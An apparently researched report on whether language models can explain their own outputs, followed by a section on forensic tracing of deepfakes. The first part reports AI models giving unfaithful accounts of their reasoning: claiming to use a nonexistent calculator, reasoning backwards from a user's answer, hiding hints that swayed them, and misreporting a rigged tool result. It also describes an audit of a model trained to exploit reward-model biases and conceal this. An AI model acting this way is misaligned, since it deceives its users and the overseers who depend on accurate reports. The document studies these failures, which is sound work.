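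Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and then how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The attribution graph showed a different method. One group of features estimated the sum at about 92, another computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, and the two results combined to give 95.

The researchers attribute this to the model having learned to add and to explain addition separately. The explanations in its training text come from people, who carry the 1. The model developed its own method as training adjusted its weights to improve its predictions, and no text describes that method. Something similar probably happens when a model explains a fabrication. People who get a fact wrong often say they misremembered it or confused two names, so a model will tend to give those reasons whether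 or not they apply.

Models also often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it used the square root of 64, as it had written. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, but it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, though these graphs are incomplete and could have missed one.

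In a third case, the user added that they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. The real value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. The written steps went from the cosine to the answer, but the model had worked backwards from the user's answer to get the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model's reasoning led to that one instead, but its answer for the square root of 64 stayed at 8 whatever they suggested.

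Anyone can run this last test without access to the weights. But the three cases don't show how common such reasoning is, because the researchers chose prompts where they already had a good idea of what they would find.

### How often written reasoning omits a cause

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured this in 12 open-weight models that reason before they answer. Young asked each model 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints that pointed to a particular option, for a total of 41,832 runs. One hint gave a professor's opinion, and another suggested that the model had chosen the option before. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Young set the temperature to zero, so sampling is unlikely to explain many of these changes, and the hint was almost certainly a cause.

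Models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these runs, with ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash the lowest and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest. They acknowledged the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5% of the time. Three ways of judging the reasoning in the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. An earlier Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues, which introduced the six hints, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

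People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint, in 10,506 runs where the model chose the wrong option the hint suggested.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
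| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 93% of its 819 runs and never in the answer. The keyword search misses paraphrases, and words such as "source" and "evaluation" can turn up in long reasoning for unrelated reasons. Some models would also have chosen the same wrong option without the hint. But these problems could hardly explain a gap this large.

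An investigator can therefore treat a mention of a hint as a good lead, but the lack of a mention doesn't rule one out. Hints are also among the easiest causes to report, since they are in the prompt. A model would need some access to its own activations to report that a familiar name had suppressed its refusal.

### Whether models can detect their own internal states

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspection. The model's report must be accurate. The report must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report. The model must not be able to infer the state from text it has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, not merely put the state into words. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 fails the first condition.

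Lindsey tested Claude models by putting a known concept into their activations. For example, he recorded the activations for a prompt in capital letters, subtracted those for a control prompt, and added the difference to the model's activations in another conversation. He had told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that the production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

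Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to diagnosis. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it, and the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its explanation therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. But it was still wrong about where the word came from, because Lindsey had inserted it both times.

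Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that models may invent further details, such as a thought feeling "overly intense". He has only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

A simpler explanation, proposed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), is that models notice something unusual without recognising that it happened in their activations. The researchers added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected real injections fairly well but often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers added "manipulated prompt" as a possible answer, the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart. The researchers had no access to the Claude version that Lindsey tested, so these results don't settle what that version can do.

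Even a high success rate can be weak evidence that a model can report the cause of its output. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, disturbed its activations on one of them, and asked it which one. It was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a probe, a simple linear classifier trained on the model's activations, was right 99.1% of the time, and 37.2% of the time on an untrained network. The disturbance was four times the size of a typical activation and evidently left a trace that was very easy to find. When the researchers disturbed a slightly later layer, the model's own accuracy fell to 37.7%.

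Other models contain information about the cause but don't report it. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its activations contained a clear signal of the injection that faded in the last layers. Adding a document to the prompt that argued AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9% and false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected state associated with pain changed a model's behaviour, and researchers could train the model to name the state without error. But simply asking the model about the state produced at most 2.2 percentage points more reports than in matched control trials.

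Training can improve self-reports. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different factors in a decision, and the models could then report those weights accurately. However, Singh and colleagues point out that a model could have stored these weights as facts about itself without observing its decisions as it makes them.

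*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes looking for computation that the decision and the report share. In the Karpathy case, an investigator could suppress the "known answer" features and check whether the model's explanation changes along with its answer. If only the answer changed, the explanation would have come from a different computation.

### Training a model to describe activations

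Researchers can train a copy of a model to describe the original model's activations in English, rather than asking the original why it gave an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduced this method, which uses a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

The verbaliser turns an activation into text. The researchers run the original model on some text and save its residual stream at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers. They give the verbaliser a fixed prompt that asks for a description and put the saved activation in place of one of the prompt's tokens. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages.

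The reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. It is a second copy of the model, cut off at the layer from which the activation came. It reads only the description and outputs a list of numbers, which the researchers compare with the original activation. Their score is the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

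If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives an error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Two untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then trained the two parts together, rewarding the verbaliser for descriptions from which the reconstructor could recover the activation, and the score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for moving too far from the earlier writing style helped keep the text readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the text turned to gibberish while the score kept rising.

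A good score is evidence for the description because the reconstructor receives only the text, so the text must carry a lot of information about the activation. But it doesn't prove that the description is true. Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a description can identify an activation while giving a false account of what the activation does. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "Belgian" whenever an activation represented something Dutch. The reconstructor could learn to turn "Belgian" into the Dutch activation, and the score would not drop.

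Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so the information is mostly in the meaning of the text. But a consistent error such as "Belgian" would survive all of these changes. An error that blatant is unlikely, because both parts start as copies of a model that uses the word normally. Subtler errors, such as describing a reaction to the format of a prompt as a belief about the user, are harder to rule out.

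Interventions provide a stronger test. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the line break mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's real activations. About half the time, the model's completion changed to match the edited description, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

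The word "mouse" was in the edited description, so the edit might just have made that word more likely. In another experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus usually gave an even one. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, Opus gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this activation affects the choice, but note that it could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs rather than a belief about the reward.

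### Two faults in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. The configuration error of August 2025 had produced a similar symptom, but this time the cause appears to have been in the training data.

In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. "Russian" appeared in descriptions of activations even before the user's mention of vodka, a possible trigger, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In each of four more conversations, which ended in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the descriptions mentioned the right language well in advance and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

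The model seemed to be guessing the user's native language from cues that weren't there. The researchers suspected the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. Such examples would teach a model to look for signs of another language behind English text. The researchers searched the training data and found some.

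The NLA's output described an internal state but did not mention faulty training data. The researchers worked out from the description what kind of data could have produced that state. This is probably the most useful result so far for the view that a model can report a cause, since it turned a strange symptom into something they could search for. Retraining the model without that data would be the decisive test.

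The other fault was a false report of a tool's result. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and used that number. An attribution graph supported this by showing features for "ends in 91" outcompeting features for "ends in 92".

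### The auditing test

Anthropic tested whether NLAs help an investigator who doesn't already suspect the answer, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training text included an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes because the study claimed that reward models give such recipes higher scores.

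The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and use tools, and it won if its report established that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for studying the model's internals.

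That is a large improvement, but auditors with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. The test was also narrower than diagnosis in general, because the auditor had to find one motive behind dozens of odd behaviours. The NLA helped to connect these behaviours but did not help to find significantly more of them. When the auditor could search the pretraining text that contained the invented study, it did well without an NLA, and adding one did not help. The results also depended on the layer used. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never the reward model.

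### Invented details, cost and causes

NLAs hallucinate as well. One description of the rabbit couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more often right than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

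An investigator can check claims about the prompt by reading it, but has no such check for claims about the model's reasoning. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

The method takes a lot of compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens. Training one for Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, not counting the initial training on summaries. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that an NLA also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model it was trained on, so some of this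 training can be shared.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to make the descriptions more reliable. They added a short final stage to the training of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in which another model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made such claims substantially more accurate, but when they applied the rewards throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

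They also found that activations can contain information the model doesn't give when asked. They had Qwen judge the historical period of a book, the age of a blogger or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read an NLA's descriptions of its activations than when it read the text.

The results for identifying causes were less encouraging. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen chose a wrong option, they asked a judge to decide from an NLA's description whether the mark had misled Qwen. Their changes improved results on most of their other tests but not on this one, and training beyond the early stage didn't improve it either. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several similar methods were no better than the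 transcript alone for predicting whether changing a prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

One possible reason is that activations record what the model is processing but contain little information about what it would have done with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing removed the mark and asked the question again to establish which of Qwen's errors came from it.

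## The view that a deepfake is explained by its maker and tools

On this view, diagnosing a deepfake means establishing which tool produced the file, what source material it used, what it was asked for, and who asked. When a campaign asks an image model for a picture of an opponent beside Hillary Clinton, a complete account of its activations would explain how the model drew Clinton, but not why the picture exists.

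Evidence about the tool, the request, the source material and the maker comes from different places. A file often contains traces of the tool, and sometimes enough information to guess the request. The source material may still be online, because makers of fakes usually start from published photographs. If a reverse image search finds the original, comparing the two pictures shows which parts the maker changed. The maker is the hardest to identify from the file alone. Identifying them normally requires account records from the company that runs the tool, or the history of who posted the file first.

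This approach suits a single deliberate fake. It works less well when one service produces thousands of similar fakes within weeks, because the people who requested them may have little in common except the tool.

### The sexualised images made with Grok

Grok's image generation and editing tools became available to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit covered in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). A user could supply a photograph of a real person with a short instruction, and Grok would produce a sexualised version. Some of the people in these pictures were children. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that ordinary photographs posted online were enough. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for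 Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure by extrapolating from a sample.

In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies. Virginia's attorney general argued that the companies had removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. "Weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," according to the lawsuit. SpaceXSI, the AI subsidiary of Musk's SpaceX, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that people who try to create such material should be prosecuted.

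Both sides can be right about the cause, because they are explaining different things. A particular picture shows a particular woman because a user chose her photograph and typed the instruction. But people wanted such pictures before December 2025, and a system that refused the request would not have produced them. The sudden increase in these pictures on X is therefore much better explained by what the tool allowed and how easy it was to access. The replies about South Africa in May 2025 were similar, in that one change at the company affected the output for many unrelated users.

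An investigator can test the role of the design by sending the same prompts to the system with different safeguards, for example with a filter on and with it off. The changes made after the scandal are a weaker test, since the publicity probably also changed how many people tried to make deepfakes. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform. That is evidence of poor moderation, but the pictures may be old, so it doesn't establish that the generator was still accepting the requests.

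### How the nudification ban divides the causes

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) treats the maker and the system as separate causes, each with its own conditions. It bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

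A provider breaks the rule if producing such material is the system's intended purpose, as with a "nudification" app. A provider also breaks it if the system's design makes the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A user breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so accidental generation doesn't count against the user, even if the provider should have prevented it.

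The second case is the legal version of the argument against Grok, because it can make a provider liable for a picture the provider never wanted. The word "reproducible" also means that a regulator has to do something close to a diagnosis, by showing that the system produces the material repeatedly. A single screenshot can't show that. The regulation lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and checking finished images. A provider could switch these off one at a time on a test system to find out which had failed. Such tests raise a legal problem when they involve child abuse material, but the regulation allows them where national law provides a defence.

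The ban covers only a small part of what this report calls deepfakes. It does not cover a cartoonish nude or a fake video of a candidate making a racist remark.

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission has also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to keep people from finding these apps, which makes distribution another possible cause. A day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge the ban, but for now anyone investigating a nudified picture has many possible tools to consider.

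### Fingerprints from averaged noise

Forensic researchers try to identify the tool from the file. One method is adapted from camera forensics, where tiny differences between the light sensors in a camera leave the same faint pattern in every photograph it takes. Francesco Marra and colleagues at the University of Naples showed in 2019 that GANs leave comparable patterns in their images, called generator fingerprints.

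To find one, an investigator collects many images from the same generator, removes the noise from each with a filter, and subtracts the filtered version from the original:

residual = image − filtered image

fingerprint ≈ average of the residuals of N images

Each residual contains the generator's constant pattern plus leftovers from that particular image. The leftovers differ between images, so averaging N residuals tends to cancel them out, shrinking them in proportion to 1/√N. If the pattern has a strength of 1 and the leftovers a strength of 10, averaging the residuals of 400 images reduces the leftovers to 10/√400 = 0.5, so the pattern stands out.

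The investigator then calculates the correlation between this fingerprint and the residual of the suspect image. With the same invented numbers, a true match gives a correlation of only about 0.09. But an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about a million values, and if they were independent, chance alone would typically give about 0.001. (Neighbouring pixels are related, so the real margin is smaller.)

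Also in 2019, Ning Yu and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise fingerprints directly. On face images, it chose correctly among four GANs and real photographs 99.4% of the time, compared with 86.6% for the averaging method. It could also distinguish copies of one GAN that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. A fingerprint can therefore identify a particular trained model, not just its design. This helps trace a file, but a retrained model may need a new reference.

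The 99.4% accuracy applies to a choice among five known sources. If the image came from a sixth, the classifier will still assign it to one of the five unless it can reject all of them. Compression and blurring also reduced accuracy sharply, though Yu and colleagues recovered most of the loss by training on images damaged in the same way. Cropping or resizing also hampers the averaging method, because the pattern no longer lines up pixel by pixel. A picture that several people have downloaded, cropped and reposted is therefore much harder to trace than a file straight from the generator.

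### Regular peaks in the frequency spectrum

Some fingerprints are easier to see after a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves of different lengths. Real photographs mostly have a smooth spectrum, with less energy at shorter wavelengths. Many generators produce extra peaks at regular intervals because they build a large picture by enlarging a small grid.

Stable Diffusion expands each position of its compressed picture into a block of 8 by 8 pixels, so any slight pattern left by that step repeats every 8 pixels. In a picture 1,024 pixels wide, the pattern repeats 128 times, and the picture's frequency spectrum can show peaks at 128 waves per picture width and at multiples of 128. The spacing of the peaks is evidence of how the generator enlarges its pictures. This narrows down the candidates but doesn't identify a single model, since many share the same step.

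In 2020 Joel Frank and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier using image spectra could separate real faces from ones made by the GAN StyleGAN without error. Riccardo Corvi and colleagues later found peaks in the spectra of images from several diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, but weaker peaks for others, such as DALL·E 2.

JPEG compression also works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and can leave peaks in the same places, so an investigator who finds them in a JPEG file has to rule out the compression first. Resizing moves the peaks. If someone shrinks the picture to 75%, a pattern that repeated every 8 pixels will repeat every 6.

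The method is also becoming less useful. *XPlainVerse* (Narang, Kuckreja et al., 2026) compares the spectra of images from successive generations of editing models with those of real photographs. Images from the newer models had spectra closer to those of real photographs, and the paper concludes that recent generators have largely eliminated the low-level traces that earlier detectors relied on.

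### Estimating an unknown generator's design

All of this assumes that the investigator has images from the right generator. In 2021, Vishal Asnani and colleagues at Michigan State University and Facebook tried to describe a previously unseen generator. One network extracts a fingerprint from a single image, and a second uses that fingerprint to predict features of the generator, such as the number of layers and the kinds of loss function used to train it.

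The system was trained on 100,000 images from 100 generators and tested on generators excluded from training. Its predictions were better than chance but contained substantial errors. Such an estimate can show that two fakes probably came from similar tools, or be evidence against a suspected tool, but it is too uncertain to identify a tool by itself. Heavy compression should also weaken the estimate, because it is based on a fingerprint, and a generator with a really new design may have no counterpart in the training data.

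### Reconstructing the image with a candidate model

If the investigator can run a suspected model, a more direct test is to see how well that model can reproduce the image. For a generator G and an image x, this means searching for the input z that makes

‖G(z) − x‖

as small as possible. The double bars stand for the total difference between the two pictures. A GAN usually reproduces its own output more closely than it can reproduce a photograph or another model's output.

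For diffusion models that work on compressed images, an investigator can avoid the search by compressing the image with the model's own encoder, expanding it with the decoder, and measuring what changed. An image that the decoder originally produced tends to change little. Jonas Ricker and colleagues used this in a 2024 method called AEROBLADE, which needed no training. On images from versions of Stable Diffusion, Kandinsky and Midjourney, it reached an average precision of 0.992, where 1 means that every generated image ranked above every real one.

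Thousands of customised versions of Stable Diffusion share the same decoder, so a small reconstruction error identifies the model family but not the version. A photograph of a clear sky also gives a small error, because it has little detail to reconstruct. JPEG compression adds detail that the decoder doesn't reproduce, which makes a generated image look more like a real one. An image from an unknown generator may give a large error with every candidate model, and the investigator then can't tell it from a photograph. For closed commercial models, usually only the company can run the test.

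### Recovering the starting noise and the prompt

A procedure such as DDIM adds no fresh noise, so each random start leads to exactly one image for a given prompt and settings. An investigator can run the steps approximately backwards to estimate the starting noise, then forwards again to see whether the image reappears. If a standard random seed and a short prompt regenerate the suspect file almost pixel for pixel, the investigator can rule out coincidence and has also identified the model and settings.

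A good reconstruction alone is weak evidence that the model made the picture. With enough freedom to adjust the noise and the prompt, a powerful model can reproduce almost any picture, including a genuine photograph. For stronger evidence, the recovered noise also has to look like ordinary random noise, and the prompt has to look like something a person might type. Compression changes the file and makes an exact recovery unlikely.

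Recovering the prompt is less precise because many prompts can lead to similar pictures. Programs either compare the image with descriptions of subjects and styles or use a network trained on images with known prompts. In a 2023 competition on the website Kaggle, entrants guessed the prompts behind Stable Diffusion images, and the best entry scored about 0.66 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. Such a score usually means a roughly correct subject with many details missing. For a deepfake, the missing details can matter most. "A politician accepting an envelope" and "a politician accepting a bribe" could produce the same picture, but only the second wording shows what the maker intended.

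### Provenance records and watermarks

A developer can save investigators much of this work by having its tool mark each file it creates. The most widely supported standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders in 2021 included Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A C2PA record lists how a file was made and edited, for instance that an AI model generated it and someone later cropped it. The record contains a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and the company behind the tool signs the record with a digital key.

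To check a file, software recalculates the hash and verifies the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the file hasn't changed since it was signed, and the holder of the signing key signed it. This is much stronger evidence than a fingerprint, and it doesn't depend on a comparison set. But a valid signature doesn't show that the scene was real. A camera that signs its pictures will also sign a photograph of a deepfake on a screen. The signer is also often a company, so the record may identify the tool but not the user.

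The record is usually stored alongside the image data, so a screenshot doesn't capture it, and many websites remove it from uploads. A watermark, by contrast, is part of the content itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID makes small changes to an image's pixels that people don't notice but a trained detector can find, often even after cropping or compression. By 2025 Google had marked more than 10 billion images and other files with it.

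For text, SynthID slightly changes which tokens the software picks, in a pattern that a detector can recognise over a long passage. It works less well for short factual answers. If the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 95%, the software can rarely pick another word without making the answer worse.

A valid watermark is good evidence that a particular company's tool produced or edited the file, but a missing one is only weak evidence that AI wasn't used, because most generators don't use that watermark. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pictures come from AI, but only 100 of these come from a generator that applies the mark, and the mark survives in 90. Of the 910 pictures without a mark, 210 are AI-made, so a missing mark lowers the probability that a picture is AI-made only from 30% to 23%. A missing C2PA record is even weaker evidence at present, since most genuine photographs don't have one either.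 People can also deliberately remove or weaken many of these marks.

European law may make the absence of a machine-readable mark somewhat more informative. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that providers of generative AI must mark their output in this way, and that the grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026. The duty applies only as far as marking is technically feasible, and it exempts tools that only assist with standard editing. Files made earlier, or with a model running on the user's own computer, will often be unmarked.

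### What a detector's heat map explains

Before anyone can trace a deepfake, someone has to recognise it as fake, often by using a detector, a classifier trained on real and fake files. Many detectors now come with explanations, which at best show why the detector classified the file as fake. They don't explain why someone made it, although reliably identifying the features that revealed the fake could help to identify the tool.

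The most common explanation of a detector's decision is a heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that most influenced it. Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, tested five ways of making one. They used frames from FaceForensics++, a collection of videos with four kinds of facial manipulation, and a detector that was right about 98% of the time on three kinds and 92% on the fourth. They divided each fake frame into about 50 segments and added faint noise only to the three that the heat map ranked highest, adjusting the noise step by step to make the detector classify the frame as real. If the heat map had found the parts that mattered, the detector's accuracy should fall a long way.

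A year later the group followed up with *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris, 2025). Four of the five methods hide or blur parts of the picture and measure how the detector's score changes. A face with a grey patch over the nose is unlike anything in the detector's training data, so the score may change because the picture is odd rather than because the nose mattered. The researchers therefore replaced each part with the same part of a nearly identical picture, which they had altered with faint noise until the detector classified it as real.

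The table gives the detector's accuracy after the noise attack on the top three segments, so lower numbers mean a better heat map. "DeepFakes" are face swaps made with autoencoders, and "Face2Face" transfers one person's expressions to another. Without an attack, accuracy was about 98% on both.

| Heat-map method | DeepFakes, ordinary masking | DeepFakes, new masking | Face2Face, ordinary masking | Face2Face, new masking |
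|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 24.5% | 20.5% | 48.4% | 39.2% |
| SHAP | 45.0% | 24.9% | 63.7% | 48.2% |
| SOBOL | 49.0% | 38.3% | 51.2% | 55.5% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 57.1% | not applicable | 73.7% | not applicable |
| RISE | 68.6% | 61.8% | 62.2% | 78.4% |

LIME did best in most of the original tests. The new masking improved LIME and SHAP on every kind of fake, but made RISE considerably worse on Face2Face. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the masking and the test use the same technique to find noise that fools the detector. LIME also had an advantage in the original comparison because it scored the same segments that the test attacked, while the other methods' maps had to be averaged over those segments.

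The ranking depends heavily on the test. Tsigos and colleagues applied two procedures to the same 150 DeepFakes images: their own and an earlier one by other researchers, which makes the heat map from the genuine version of a picture and then attacks the same places in the fake. LIME came first under their procedure and last under the earlier one. Their procedure is more relevant to diagnosis because it explains the verdict on the fake. Still, the heat map an investigator shows to a court could look quite different if made with another reasonable method.

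Another test of a heat map is whether it points to the part that somebody altered. In *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors*, Baldassarre, Debard and colleagues (2022) made test videos with a known altered region by copying only the eyes, nose or mouth from a fake video into the real version. In one example that they present as well focused, 18.1% of the heat lay inside the altered region, though a region like the eyes covers only a small part of the picture.

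Heat outside the altered region can mark genuine features that contributed to the detector's result. For example, a detector could detect a mismatch between a smiling mouth and frowning eyes, in which case the genuine eyes are part of the evidence. A map can therefore accurately show what the detector used and still mislead an investigator about where the manipulation is. Baldassarre and colleagues also found that explanations can be meaningless when the detector performs poorly, so an investigator should check the detector's accuracy on similar files before looking at any map.

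### Concepts inside a detector

A heat map may highlight the mouth without showing what looked wrong about it. In *Why Fake?* (July 2026), Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas instead looked for concepts in a detector's activations. They took a detector trained on FaceForensics++ and split the activations in one late layer into 16 directions. They named most of the directions after the part of the face where each was active and the verdict it favoured, such as "fake nose" or "real eyes".

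The study includes interventions, which a heat map lacks. The researchers inserted the concept values from one image into the activations for another, and the detector then gave the first image's verdict 87.34% of the time. They could also correct 99.8% of the detector's mistakes by adding and removing selected concepts.

Both figures are less conclusive than they look. About 78% of the test images were fake, so if the researchers paired images at random, the two images in a pair would have the same true label about 66% of the time anyway. The 99.8% shows only that the concepts can steer the verdict. For example, one of the 16 directions pushed the detector strongly towards "real", with a sensitivity score of 0.98, but was not active in any image.

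The most useful results for tracing a tool are how often each concept appeared in each kind of fake. FaceSwap uses conventional graphics to paste one face onto another, and NeuralTextures changes the expression around the mouth.

| Concept | Real | DeepFakes | FaceSwap | Face2Face | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nose | 1.1% | 91.4% | 60.5% | 10.9% | 3.1% |
| Fake skin | 3.4% | 66.4% | 5.9% | 75.6% | 4.0% |
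| Fake nose and mouth | 23.6% | 32.4% | 35.9% | 81.7% | 24.0% |
| Real eyes | 84.3% | 6.5% | 12.5% | 21.0% | 80.2% |

A face with the concepts "fake nose" and "fake skin" but without "fake nose and mouth" is probably a DeepFakes swap, while "fake skin" together with "fake nose and mouth" suggests Face2Face. In these cases, an explanation of the detector also provides some evidence of how the file was made. This doesn't work for NeuralTextures, whose concept profile is almost the same as that of real faces, so the presence of these concepts doesn't explain how the detector recognises those fakes.

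The labels can also mislead. "Fake neck" was active in 96.8% of real images, so an investigator who took the label literally would call nearly all of them fake. Vanian and colleagues point out that the concepts probably don't transfer to other detectors or datasets. All four kinds of fake in this dataset predate today's diffusion models.

### Whether written explanations match the detector's evidence

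Newer detectors built on models that handle both images and text can give written reasons, such as a shadow falling the wrong way. Narang and colleagues built XPlainVerse to test such explanations, using about a million real and manipulated images, with fakes from twelve generators. For each fake, a model wrote a reference explanation, given the original photograph, the editing instruction and a list of the differences.

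They then measured each detector's F1 score and EvidenceScore. The F1 score combines the share of a detector's "fake" verdicts that are right with the share of fakes that it catches. The EvidenceScore compares the visual clues in the detector's explanation with those in the reference. If the reference supports two of the explanation's four clues and the explanation covers two of the reference's eight, the shares are 0.5 and 0.25, and the score is their harmonic mean, 0.33. The first three models in the table had extra training on XPlainVerse, but Gemini did not.

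| Model | F1, familiar generators | F1, new generators | EvidenceScore, familiar | EvidenceScore, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 96.2% | 25.1% | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4% | 32.7% | 0.37 | 0.22 |
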